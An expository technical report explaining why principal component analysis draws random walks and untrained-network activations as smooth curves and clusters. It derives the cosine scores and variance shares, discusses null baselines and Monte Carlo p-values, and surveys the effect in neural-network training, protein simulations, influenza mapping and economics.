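# Spurious curves and clusters in projections of random walks and untrained networks

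## What is a projection, and what does it mean to compare one with a null baseline?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training an optimiser, usually some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), works out on a small batch of examples how to change each weight so that the error falls, changes it a little, and goes on to the next batch. One setting of all $d$ weights is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions. The sequence of settings that training passes through, the training trajectory, is a path in that space. (Researchers also record a network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs over time, and call that a trajectory too.)

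The spaces are large. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) gives about 25 million weights for ResNet-50, a popular image-recognition network, and more than a billion for language models already common at the time.

A second kind of point comes from running the network. For a given input, each layer computes a vector called its activation. This vector is a point in a space with one dimension per unit in the layer, so a thousand inputs give a thousand points at each layer. A layer might have a hundred units in a toy network and thousands in a large language model.

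Nobody can see a space like that directly, so people draw a projection. They pick a direction, given by a vector $u$ of length one, and replace each point $x$ with the number $u \cdot x$, which measures how far $x$ lies along $u$. Two perpendicular directions give each point two coordinates, which can be plotted on a page. The choice of directions matters because the plot discards whatever lies at right angles to both, so points that are far apart in the full space can land on the same spot.

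Random directions work badly for projecting training trajectories. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions are almost perpendicular. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, quote an expected cosine of roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, which is 0.00016 for 25 million weights (own arithmetic). If the path keeps to a few directions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all of them, and the projection shows almost no movement. When Li and colleagues plotted SGD this way, they had to zoom in very far to see anything, and the path then looked like a jittery scribble. An older compromise used one random direction and the direction from the start of training to its end. The random axis again showed almost no movement, so the path looked straight when it was not.

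### Principal component analysis on four points

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the directions from the data instead. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the first principal component as the unit-length direction along which the data vary most, the second as the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variance, and so on.

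In an invented example, a network with only two weights is saved four times during training, and each save is a point with two coordinates. The mean of the four points is (3, 5). Centring subtracts this mean from every point, so that PCA measures spread around the mean rather than distance from zero.

| Snapshot | Weights | Centred | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
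| 1 | (1, 1) | (−2, −4) | −4.24 | 1.41 |
| 2 | (1, 5) | (−2, 0) | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| 3 | (3, 7) | (0, 2) | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| 4 | (7, 7) | (4, 2) | 4.24 | 1.41 |

Write the centred points as the rows of a matrix $\hat X$. Then

$$\hat X^T \hat X = \begin{pmatrix} 24 & 16 \\ 16 & 24 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it stretches without turning. Here they are $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, with stretch factor (eigenvalue) 40, and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue 8. The score of a point on a component is its coordinate along that direction, so snapshot 1 has the score $(-2-4)/\sqrt{2} = -4.24$ on the first component. A PCA plot is a plot of these scores. Their signs are arbitrary, because multiplying a component by −1 only mirrors the plot.

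The eigenvalues also give the explained variance. *Explained variance in PCA* (2017), a short tutorial, defines a component's explained variance as the variance along that component divided by the total variance over all components. For several components, their shares are added. In the example, the first component explains 40/48, or 83%, of the variance, and the second explains the other 17%.

The procedure is the same for a real network, with one row per snapshot and one column per weight. After centring, $n$ points span at most $n-1$ directions, so a thousand snapshots have at most 999 components with any variance, whether the network has a hundred thousand weights or a billion. Percentages such as "80% of the variance" refer to the variance among those snapshots.

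The components also do not determine the shape of the data. Dyer and Kording draw three data sets with identical principal components: a plain oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

### Paths and clouds

The four dots in the example form a U when joined in the order of the snapshots, because the first score rises steadily while the second falls and then rises again. Without that order, the plot shows only four dots at the corners of a trapezium, and a reader can't tell which came first.

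A trajectory plot shows points ordered in time, and people use the shape of the curve to claim that training turned a corner, went round in a loop, or entered a new phase. Consecutive snapshots lie close together because each one is the previous one plus a small change, which would be true even if the changes were meaningless. A random walk, a path in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step with mean zero, has the same property, so it is a natural null baseline for a training trajectory.

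A cluster plot shows unordered points, typically one activation per input, and is used to make claims about groups. *Visualizing Representations*, an early explainer on pictures of hidden layers, compares the raw pixels of handwritten digit images with the activations of a trained network's hidden layer. The ten digit classes are tangled in the pixels and much more separated in the hidden layer, which the explainer attributes to training. That may well be right, but this comparison cannot show how much an untrained network, one with the same architecture and freshly drawn random weights, would have separated the classes. The useful baselines for cluster plots are structureless noise and untrained networks. A random walk is of little use because the points have no order.

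### How the random walk came in

For *Stuck in a What?*, Lipton (2016) trained a convolutional network (a standard design for images) with 819,557 weights on handwritten digits for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and saved all the weights after each epoch. In a PCA of these snapshots, the first two components explained 81.39% of the variance and the first ten explained 95.63%. The snapshots traced a smooth curve, and Lipton speculated that the smoothness and low dimension might help predict where in weight space to look next.

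Lorch (2016), in *Visualizing Deep Network Training Trajectories with PCA*, described the shapes in more detail. One set of runs trained a network with 145,578 weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and took a thousand snapshots, one every five steps. Another trained a network with 431,080 weights on handwritten digits and took two thousand snapshots. In every successful run, the score on the first component moved in only one direction, while the score on the second rose and then fell, usually peaking near the halfway point. Some of the later components, when plotted against each other, traced circles or Lissajous curves, the looping figures that appear when two coordinates are sinusoids of different frequency.

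Lorch interpreted the loops as oscillations in the training itself. This fit an existing theory that, near a minimum of the loss, gradient descent with momentum (an optimiser that keeps part of its previous step) behaves in the limit like a system of coupled, damped springs. The pattern appeared with two optimisers and two data sets, which Lorch read as a hint that harmonic oscillation might be common to gradient-based training. But Lorch wrote that nobody yet knew what the first two components represented.

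Li and colleagues then used PCA to plot optimiser paths over contours of the loss for a nine-layer image classifier. Two dimensions accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variation in those paths. They concluded that descent paths are very low dimensional, and connected this with broad, nearly convex valleys in the loss that draw the path towards a nearby minimum.

None of this work showed what PCA produces without training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein generated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, ran PCA on it, and got Lissajous curves. They calculated that, in the limit of many steps and many more dimensions than steps, roughly 60% of a walk's variance falls on the first component and about 80% on the first two. The 80% is rounded up generously, since their formula gives 76% for two components. It gives 94% for ten (own arithmetic), and both figures are still uncomfortably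 close to Lipton's 81% and 96%.

A random walk has no loss to reduce, yet its projection is also a smooth curve with most of the variance in two components. Those features alone are therefore not a finding about networks. The projection method could also explain why the same shape appears across optimisers and data sets, which had looked like evidence for a law of training. ResNet-50's trajectory did differ from a random walk in having more variance on its first component, so it kept some consistent direction.

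The problem predates deep learning. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020), a plain-language account of the effect, notes that a 1994 book on human genetics ran PCA on genetic data and found similar periodic patterns, and that a 2008 paper explained them. PCA remains in use. In *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, Hu, Jain and colleagues (2025) recommend it, together with hidden Markov models (which sort a sequence into a few hidden states), for identifying distinct phases of training.

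### Null baselines and the Monte Carlo p-value

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used the random walk as a null baseline. A null baseline is data or a network that is known to lack the claimed structure and is put through the same analysis for comparison. If the pattern also appears in the baseline, it is not evidence for the structure.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper runs a similar test on an untrained copy of BERT, a language model. It feeds the network 300 film-review sentences, averages the activations over each sentence, and runs PCA at every layer. It then correlates the scores on each component with whether the review was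 positive or negative. Some of these correlations are significant at the usual 5% level, even though the network has learned nothing about films or sentiment.

According to the paper, this example is easy to handle because a standard correction for multiple tests would remove the false positives. With 12 layers and 10 components, for instance, there are 120 correlations, and about six would be significant at the 5% level by chance (own arithmetic).

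To turn the comparison into a number, one first settles on a statistic $T$, a single figure that is large when the pattern is strong. It might be the share of variance in two components, or the accuracy with which a probe (a simple model trained on activations) predicts a label. One computes $T_{\text{obs}}$ on the real network, then draws $B$ null cases at random and computes $T_1, \dots, T_B$ on those. The Monte Carlo p-value is

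$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1},$$

that is, one plus the number of null results at least as large as the observed one, divided by $B+1$.

The added ones count the observed result as a member of the group. If the real network were just another draw from the null, each of the $B+1$ results would be equally likely to be the largest, so the real one would rank first with probability $1/(B+1)$ (ignoring ties). Without the correction, a result that beat every null draw would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of draws can justify. The correction keeps the false-alarm rate within the chosen level for any $B$, so $B$ affects only how finely the p-values are spaced and how likely the test is to detect a real effect. The smallest possible p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$ for $B = 20$ and $1/101 \approx 0.0099$ for $B = 100$. Twenty draws are therefore enough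 for the 5% level only if the real network beats them all. If a single null draw matches it, the p-value rises to $2/21 \approx 0.095$.

A small p-value rejects only the null that was tested. Suppose someone compared Lipton's 81.39% with the values from a hundred plain random walks of the same length. In so many dimensions, such walks all give values near 76%, so the real path's value would probably be higher than every one of them, for a p-value of 0.0099 (Lipton did not run this test). That would show that the path is somewhat more directed than a walk with equal steps. It would not show that anything oscillates, or even that the path's value is higher than that of a walk whose steps shrink over time. A report should therefore give the size of the gap and the null used along with the p-value.

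The other condition is that every null draw goes through the whole analysis, including the choice of components, which is the step people are most likely to skip. Each random walk needs its own PCA. Projecting the walks onto the real trajectory's components puts everything on the same axes, but it invalidates the comparison because those components are arbitrary directions relative to an independent walk. Two arbitrary directions out of 25 million capture about two parts in 25 million of the variance of a walk that spreads evenly over all of them, and nearly any real trajectory would exceed that.

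Choosing plots by eye is part of the analysis, so the null baseline has to include it. Lorch projected each trajectory onto every pair and triplet of the top 12 components, which makes 66 pairs and 220 triplets (own arithmetic), and chose by hand the plots that brought out a visual feature. This is acceptable in exploratory work, and Lorch disclosed it. But a fair null for the most striking of 286 plots is the most striking of the 286 plots that a random walk yields, by a measure of "striking" fixed beforehand. In the BERT example, the analyst would record the largest correlation over all layers and components for the real network and for each null network, then compare those maxima, which also accounts for multiple testing. The same rule applies to settings. An analyst who tried five values of a plotting parameter on the real data and kept the clearest picture should do the same for each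 null draw.

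## Why does PCA draw a random walk as a smooth curve?

PCA draws a random walk as a smooth arc, and nearly the same arc for every walk, even though the walk changes direction at random at every step. This happens because PCA scores depend only on the distances between the walk's positions, and in many dimensions chance barely affects those distances.

Moore and Ahmed worked out the variance shares in *High dimensional random walks can appear low dimensional* (2017), a year before Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein did. The derivation below uses their matrix, but the steps connecting it to the result are this report's own.

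### Perpendicular steps

Let the walk start at the origin and take independent steps $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ in $d$ dimensions, each with mean zero and an average squared length of 1. The position after $t$ steps is $x_t = \xi_1 + \dots + \xi_t$.

If the steps spread evenly over all dimensions, the inner product of two of them averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$. In 10,000 dimensions that is 0.01, which puts the angle between them within about 0.6 degrees of a right angle (own arithmetic). So suppose that all the steps are exactly perpendicular and exactly of length 1. In the inner product of two positions, every step that both positions contain then contributes 1 and everything else contributes 0. For instance, $x_3 \cdot x_5 = 3$, because the two positions share the first three steps. In general

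$$x_s \cdot x_t = \min(s,t), \qquad \|x_t - x_s\|^2 = |t-s|.$$

The second equation is Pythagoras' theorem applied to the steps between the two positions. Both equations contain only the times, not the directions that the walk took.

*Random Walks in the High-Dimensional Limit I* (Kabluchko and Marynych, 2022) proves a rigorous version of this. As the numbers of steps and dimensions both increase, the rescaled path converges to a fixed, non-random shape called the Wiener spiral. On this spiral, the distance between the points at times $s$ and $t$ is $\sqrt{|t-s|}$, and any two chords that don't overlap in time are perpendicular. The theorem requires that the coordinates are uncorrelated, that no coordinate keeps a fixed share of the variance as their number grows, and that the effect of rare, very long steps is limited. It covers walks that move along a single coordinate axis at each step.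 *Set-indexed and multiple sums in high dimensions* (2026) extends the theorem to sums with several indices instead of a single time index, which converge to generalised spirals.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein assume many more dimensions than steps. Kabluchko and Marynych require only that both numbers grow, and either may grow faster. A formula in Moore and Ahmed helps to explain why this weaker condition is enough. For Gaussian steps, the squared distance between the positions at times $s$ and $t$ is proportional to $|t-s|$ times a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The relative spread of that variable is $\sqrt{2/d}$, so in 10,000 dimensions the squared distance typically differs from its mean by about 1.4%, whether the positions are ten steps or a million steps apart (own arithmetic). The overall shape therefore needs only a large $d$,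 although the small later components need a larger one.

### From distances to cosines

The previous section found principal components from $\hat X^T \hat X$, which has one row per dimension. For a walk it is easier to use $K = \hat X \hat X^T$, the matrix of inner products between centred positions, which has one row per point in time. If $v$ is a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$, its scores form the list $y = \hat X v$, and

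$$K y = \hat X \hat X^T \hat X v = \lambda \hat X v = \lambda y.$$

The list of scores is therefore an eigenvector of $K$ with the same eigenvalue, $\lambda$, which is also its squared length. A PCA plot of a trajectory shows two eigenvectors of $K$ against each other. For a high-dimensional walk, $K$ depends only on time, so the plot does too.

The entries of $K$ are awkward after centring, but the differences between successive positions are not, because subtracting the mean leaves them alone. They are still the steps $\xi_2, \dots, \xi_n$. Let $D$ be the matrix that takes these $n-1$ differences. The steps are perpendicular and of length 1, so $D K D^T = I$. Multiplying by $D^T$ on the left and $D$ on the right gives $LKL = L$, where

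$$L = D^T D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & & & \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & & \\ & \ddots & \ddots & \ddots & \\ & & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ & & & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is the Laplacian of a path graph, a row of $n$ dots with a link between each dot and the next. It compares each entry in a list of numbers with its neighbours, so it turns a constant list into zeros. $K$ does too, because centred positions add up to zero. On every list that sums to zero, $K$ undoes $L$, so $K$ is the pseudo-inverse of $L$. The two matrices therefore have the same eigenvectors, and each non-zero eigenvalue of $K$ is the reciprocal of the matching eigenvalue of $L$.

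The eigenvectors of $L$ are cosines. Take $u_t = \cos(\pi k(t-\tfrac12)/n)$ for some whole number $k$ from 1 to $n-1$. The identity $\cos(a-b)+\cos(a+b) = 2\cos a\cos b$ gives

$$2u_t - u_{t-1} - u_{t+1} = \left(2 - 2\cos\frac{\pi k}{n}\right)u_t = 4\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{2n}\right)u_t.$$

The first and last dots have only one neighbour each, and the shift by half a step takes care of them. It makes $u_0 = u_1$ and $u_{n+1} = u_n$, so the missing neighbour would have added nothing to the comparison. The eigenvalues of $K$ are therefore

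$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{4\sin^2(\pi k/2n)}.$$

To get the explained variance, divide by the total. The squared distances of $n$ points from their mean add up to the sum of the squared distances over all pairs, divided by $n$. Here that is $\frac1n\sum_{s<t}(t-s) = (n^2-1)/6$. In a long walk, for the early components, $\sin x$ is nearly $x$, so $\lambda_k \approx n^2/(\pi^2k^2)$ and the share of component $k$ is

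$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first four principal components explain 60.8%, 15.2%, 6.8% and 3.8% of the variance. Recording a long walk for ten times as many steps doesn't change these shares, because the walk's length cancels out when each component's variance is divided by the total.

### Four positions by hand

The smallest walk worth computing has four positions, and each of its steps can go along a fresh axis, which makes the steps exactly perpendicular. Its inner products $\min(s,t)$, before and after centring, are

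$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\1&2&2&2\\1&2&3&3\\1&2&3&4 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad K = \frac18\begin{pmatrix} 7&1&-3&-5\\1&3&-1&-3\\-3&-1&3&1\\-5&-3&1&7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $n=4$, the formula gives the eigenvalues 1.707, 0.5 and 0.293. They add up to 2.5, which is $(4^2-1)/6$ and also the sum of the diagonal of $K$. Multiplying $K$ by the vector $(1,-1,-1,1)$ gives 0.5 times the same vector, which confirms the middle eigenvalue. The scores are the cosines, rescaled so that the squares in each column add up to that column's eigenvalue. All figures are this report's own arithmetic.

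| Time | Position | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 | Score on component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | −0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Explained variance | | 68.3% | 20% | 11.7% |

The first component explains more here than in a long walk because only three components share the variance. The first two columns trace a U, like the four invented snapshots in the previous section. But the actual path turns at a right angle at every step, and no two of its turns lie in the same plane.

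### The parabola and the other curves

Write $\theta = \pi(t-\tfrac12)/n$, which runs from nearly 0 at the start of the walk to nearly $\pi$ at the end. In a long walk the scores are

$$y_k(t) = \frac{A}{k}\cos k\theta, \qquad A = \frac{\sqrt{2n}}{\pi}.$$

Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the second score is a quadratic function of the first:

$$y_2 = \frac{y_1^2}{A} - \frac{A}{2}.$$

A plot of component 2 against component 1 is therefore a parabola. Likewise, $\cos 3\theta = 4\cos^3\theta - 3\cos\theta$, so a plot of component 3 against component 1 is a cubic with one hump and one dip. In general, component $k$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ in component 1.

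When neither axis is the first component, the curve can loop or retrace its path. With component 2 across and component 3 up, it starts at the top right, crosses itself once and ends at the bottom right, like a simple drawing of a fish. Plotting component 4 against component 2 gives a parabola again, but the walk follows it out and back. All of these are Lissajous curves.

$\cos\theta$ moves in only one direction, while $\cos 2\theta$, with its sign flipped, rises to a peak at the halfway point and then falls. This is very close to the pattern Lorch found in training runs. In a random walk, the peak that looks like a turning point in training comes at the midpoint of whatever stretch the analyst recorded. If the analyst recorded only the first half of the same walk, the peak would move to the quarter mark of the full walk.

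### Where the jaggedness goes

The walk itself is as jagged as ever. Its irregularity is spread evenly over all $n-1$ components, and the plot shows two of them.

The squared length of the walk's steps is spread evenly over the components. On component $k$, the squared changes in score from one position to the next add up to $y^TLy$, which equals the eigenvalue of $K$ times the matching eigenvalue of $L$. These two eigenvalues are reciprocals, so the sum is exactly 1 for every component (own derivation). In a walk with 1,000 positions, the 999 steps have a total squared length of 999, and each of the 999 components gets 1. The first two components therefore show about 0.2% of the squared length of the steps, but 76% of the variance of the positions.

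The walk moves equally along every component, but its variance differs greatly between them because variance measures how far the positions are from the mean. On component 1, the small moves all have the same sign and add up to one long sweep. On the last component, they alternate in sign and cancel, so the walk stays near the mean. PCA sorts components by variance, so for a random walk it sorts them from slow to fast oscillation.

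The projection preserves distances between far-apart positions much better than it preserves individual steps. For the 1,000-position walk, the first score spans about 28.5 units, while the true distance between the two ends is about 31.6 (own arithmetic). The plot therefore shows about nine tenths of the end-to-end distance but almost none of the walk's detours.

PCA can find a single direction in which hundreds of independent steps all move the same way because it computes that direction after the walk is over. The first component is a weighted sum of all the steps, with positive weights that are largest in the middle of the walk, so each step moves the walk slightly forward along it. An axis chosen beforehand has no such relation to the steps, so the walk jitters back and forth along it.

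Moore and Ahmed tried this for a different purpose. They computed the components of the first half of a 100-dimensional walk and measured the second half's variance along them. The strong bias towards the first component largely disappeared. When they cut the second half into stretches of 25 steps and averaged the variances, the average was roughly the same for every component, so the first component, which summarized the earlier steps well, had no power to predict new ones.

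### The simulation and the published proof

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory on their walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. They plotted the first five scores over time alongside the predicted cosines, and the two generally differed by less than the width of the lines.

The variance shares also followed $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ closely, except that the last components had slightly more variance than predicted. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein attribute the excess to the finite number of dimensions. A finite number of steps would also produce an excess, because the formula replaces $\sin x$ with $x$. For the last component of a long walk, the exact eigenvalue is about 2.5 times the approximate one (own arithmetic). The excess doesn't affect the two or three components that people plot.

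The proof is less sound than the simulation. It begins with the equation $SX = R$, where the rows of $R$ are the steps and $S$ has ones on the diagonal and −1 just below it. It then replaces $S$ with a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. This only adds a −1 in the top right corner, but it makes the analysis much easier because the eigenvectors of every circulant matrix are known sines and cosines.

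That one entry links the last position back to the first. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note in a footnote that the new matrix exactly represents a closed random walk, one that returns to where it began. *PCA of High Dimensional Trajectory* (2022), a set of notes on the proof, derives the eigenvalues of the circulant version of $S^TS$ as $2 - 2\cos(2\pi k/n)$. They come in equal pairs, one for a sine and one for a cosine. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein have $\cos(\pi k/n)$ in place of $\cos(2\pi k/n)$, which is correct for an open walk but does not follow from the circulant matrix. Their later formula, for a walk with a pull towards a minimum, uses the closed-walk frequency, $\cos(2\pi k/n)$.

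Could the difference fade as the walk gets longer? The paper relies on a theorem that banded matrices of this kind approach circulant ones as they grow, and the 2022 notes also treat the two boundary conditions as equivalent for long walks. But that kind of convergence concerns the eigenvalues taken as a whole, and changing a few entries hardly affects an average over thousands of them. The leading principal components come from the handful of smallest eigenvalues of $S^TS$, and there the open and closed walks differ at every length. (The circulant matrix also has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the inverse that the proof needs does not exist.)

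A second problem is that the paper drops centring partway through, on the grounds that it changes neither the eigenvectors nor the eigenvalues. This is true for the sines and cosines of a closed walk, but not for an open walk. Kabluchko and Marynych give coordinates for the spiral measured from its starting point, and these are sines, the first of which covers a quarter of a wave. With centring, they would be cosines, the first of which covers half a wave. The table compares the limits for long walks (own arithmetic).

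| Walk | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 2 against component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, centred | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% | parabola |
| Open, not centred | 81.1% | 9.0% | 3.2% | half of a cubic |
| Closed | 30.4% | 30.4% | 7.6% | circle |

An analyst who forgets to subtract the mean will find 81% on the first component of a pure random walk (middle row), and could easily mistake the excess over 61% for a sign of directed movement.

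Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also give the uncentred total variance, $n(n+1)/2$. Dividing the eigenvalues by it gives shares of $2/(\pi^2k^2)$, which add up to one third. They then require the shares to add up to 1, which triples each one and gives the correct formula. The simulation supports this result independently of the proof, but a reader who follows the equations line by line will not reach it.

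Moore and Ahmed's matrix and total, $(n-1)(n+1)/6$, were already correct, although Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say that they correct errors in both. Moore and Ahmed's paper does omit a factor of 3 from the formula for walks of finite length. The 2022 notes derive the correct total again but misprint $n$ as $n+1$ inside the cosine of their last formula. To compute a baseline for a short trajectory, it is better to use $\lambda_k$ and $(n^2-1)/6$ as derived above than to copy a formula from any of the three sources.

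Moore and Ahmed, like Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, round the share of the variance explained by the first two components up to 80%. Both papers correctly give 12 as the number of components needed to explain 95%, but Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say that 99% takes about 66, when 61 are enough (own arithmetic).

### Proteins, influenza and neurons

Researchers in other fields saw these curves before anyone ran PCA on network weights. Molecular dynamics simulations compute how the atoms of a protein move, and their users often run PCA on the atoms' positions over time. Berk Hess published a comparison of such results with random diffusion in 2000. Four years later, a user of the simulation package GROMACS asked its mailing list why a PCA plot formed a semicircle even though the protein hardly moved. Hess (2004), in *ED analysis*, replied that the semicircle did not mean the trajectory was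 curved. Random diffusion gives half a cosine on the first component and a full cosine, with half the amplitude, on the second. The resulting parabola is twice as wide as it is high, like a semicircle, which is probably why the plot looked like one (own arithmetic).

That field later used the effect to test for convergence, meaning whether a simulation has run long enough for its components to reflect the protein and not just random motion. Schultze (2021) describes resemblance to a cosine as a very powerful criterion for this. The usual measure is the cosine content, the squared correlation between a component's scores over time and the cosine that a random walk would give.

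Moore and Ahmed came to the problem by studying influenza. Laboratory tests measure how well antibodies against one strain of the H3N2 virus block another, and earlier researchers had used the results to make a map that places similar strains close together. A two-dimensional map predicted held-out measurements about as well as maps with more dimensions did. Moore and Ahmed showed that this is not evidence that the virus evolves in so few dimensions. They simulated evolution as a random walk in 100 dimensions, hid 10% of the simulated measurements and fitted maps with between 2 and 20 dimensions to the rest. Maps with more than two dimensions again predicted the hidden measurements no better than a two-dimensional map.

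Moore and Ahmed then looked for a statistic that does depend on the number of dimensions. In a high-dimensional walk, the squared distance between positions grows in a nearly straight line with the time between them, while in a low-dimensional walk the line is ragged. They measured this raggedness in the influenza data and in simulated walks, running 10,000 walks for each number of dimensions they tried. Walks with fewer than ten dimensions were unlikely to give a line as straight as the real one, so they took ten as a lower bound and called thirty or more quite likely. The bound relies on the assumption that the virus moves like a random walk, possibly one that avoids its own past positions, which the analysis does not test. The method can still recover information that the PCA plot loses.

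In neuroscience, PCA also produces these curves from data that are not random walks. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed, as Dyer and Kording recount, that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth in time or space, and from brief signals that occur at shifted times. Dyer and Kording connect this with an older finding that PCA of natural images yields wave patterns. Neighbouring moments in a smooth signal have similar values, so a few slow waves capture most of the variance, much as they do for a random walk.

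Cosine-shaped scores therefore do not show what process produced them. *Random Matrix Theory in molecular dynamics analysis* (Palese, 2015) reports a suggestion that protein motion over short times is essentially noise, because its leading components look like those of random diffusion. The shape alone cannot support that conclusion, since slow, perfectly regular movement can also produce cosines. Similarly, if a network's training trajectory projects to a parabola, the curve does not show that the weights moved at random.

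## When does the random-walk curve appear, and what changes its shape?

The derivation of the cosines assumes that all steps of the walk are perpendicular, independent and equally long, and that the position is recorded after every step. Training breaks each of these assumptions to some degree. Several of these departures leave the smooth curve almost intact, but a few change it in ways an analyst could mistake for an event in training. Throughout this section, $n$ is the number of recorded positions, and a typical random step has length 1.

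### Too few dimensions

A two-dimensional walk has only two principal components, so a PCA plot shows the whole walk, rotated but just as jagged. For a three-dimensional walk, the plot drops one direction and keeps the jaggedness in the other two. PCA can produce a smooth curve only when it has many nearly perpendicular steps to combine.

The share of variance explained by the first component is a poor guide to the number of dimensions in a walk. When Moore and Ahmed simulated walks in different numbers of dimensions, the average share stayed close to 61%, although low-dimensional walks varied more around it. The parabola is more informative because it emerges as the number of dimensions grows. A clean parabola may look like evidence of few dimensions, but it suggests a walk in many.

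Some of the best figures on how many dimensions are enough come from economics, where researchers run PCA on hundreds of economic series at once and treat each series as a dimension. Unrelated series that each wander like a random walk together form one high-dimensional walk. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) showed that a few components of such data absorb nearly all the variation, and that the standard criteria then report a few common causes where there are none. Onatski and Wang advise running the same analysis on the steps as well as the positions. For a plain walk, the dominant components vanish in the analysis of the steps, because the steps have no preferred direction. Earlier, the economist Uhlig had simulated unrelated series about as persistent as 245 real ones, and the simulated plot matched the real one so closely that he first suspected a coding error.

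Onatski and Wang (2024), in *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, give that explanation and measure how fast the smooth waves emerge. They simulated 20 to 1,000 series at 20 to 1,000 time points, with 1,000 runs for each combination, and compared the scores with the waves their theory predicts. At 1,000 time points, the typical mismatch on the first component (one minus the correlation) was 22% with 20 series, 4% with 100 and 0.3% with 1,000. Adding time points made little difference; with 20 series, the mismatch fell only from 23% at 20 time points to 22% at 1,000.

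The simulation with 100 series and 1,000 time points had ten times as many steps as dimensions, and its first component was still within 4% of its wave. Having many more dimensions than steps is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the leading waves to appear, which agrees with Kabluchko and Marynych's theorem. The third component was off by 12%. A walk in 100 dimensions also has at most 100 components, so it can't produce 999 cosines.

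### Noise that is stronger in some directions

A network may have 25 million weights and still take most of its random steps along a few directions. The relevant number is then the effective dimension of the steps, the number of directions that carry a substantial part of their variance. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the steps along direction $i$, one way to compute it is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}.$$

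When $m$ directions share the variance equally, $D = m$. The inner product of two independent steps has a typical size of $1/\sqrt D$ (own derivation), so $D$ plays the same role as the number of dimensions does for evenly spread steps.

Onatski and Wang's theorems use a simpler measure, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. Call it $r$. A short inequality in the *Supplement to "Spurious Factor Analysis"* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) amounts to $r \le D \le r^2$, so one measure grows without limit exactly when the other does. Their theorems require only this growth, at whatever rate the number of steps grows. (Moore and Ahmed also use the term "effective dimensionality", but for the number of components that explain a given share of the positions' variance. A walk whose steps have a very high effective dimension has positions with a low one.)

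Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested uneven noise with a walk of 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions. They filled a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix $R$ with random normal numbers and drew the steps from a Gaussian with covariance $RR^T$. The $k$th principal component's share of the variance again followed $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ closely, except for the last components. The curves were rougher than in 10,000 dimensions, but so were the curves they plotted for a walk with even noise in 1,000 dimensions.

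This test was mild, because a random matrix of this kind gives its strongest direction only about four times the average variance and lowers the effective dimension from 1,000 to about 500 (own arithmetic). Moore and Ahmed tested a larger imbalance in 100 dimensions, giving each of 14 directions 100 times the variance of each of the other 86, which makes $D$ about 16. PCA still put most of the variance on the first component, but the 14 strong directions showed up when they applied the first half's components to short stretches of the second half, as they had for the even walk.

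A single direction can distort the curve even more. If one direction out of 25 million carries half the variance of the steps, $D$ is about 4, and that direction's jagged path shows up in the plot.

### Momentum

If momentum keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of the previous step, then in Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's version for a random walk each random kick continues to push the walk for about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. They show that the scores are still cosines when the walk is long. Their formula for the eigenvalues can be factored, and momentum then appears as a multiplier on the variance of component $k$ (own derivation):

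$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2 + 4\gamma\sin^2(\pi k/2n)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is about 100 for the slowest oscillations and 0.28 for the fastest. Because the kicks persist, they add up over slow oscillations but cancel over fast ones.

If the walk is much longer than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, all the components with sizable shares receive nearly the same multiplier, so it barely changes those shares. In a shorter walk, the first component has a larger share. For $\gamma = 0.9$, its share is about 62% over 1,000 steps and about 75% over 100 (own arithmetic). Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formula on walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found very close agreement, except in the first few components at $\gamma = 0.999$, where a kick lasts about as long as the whole walk.

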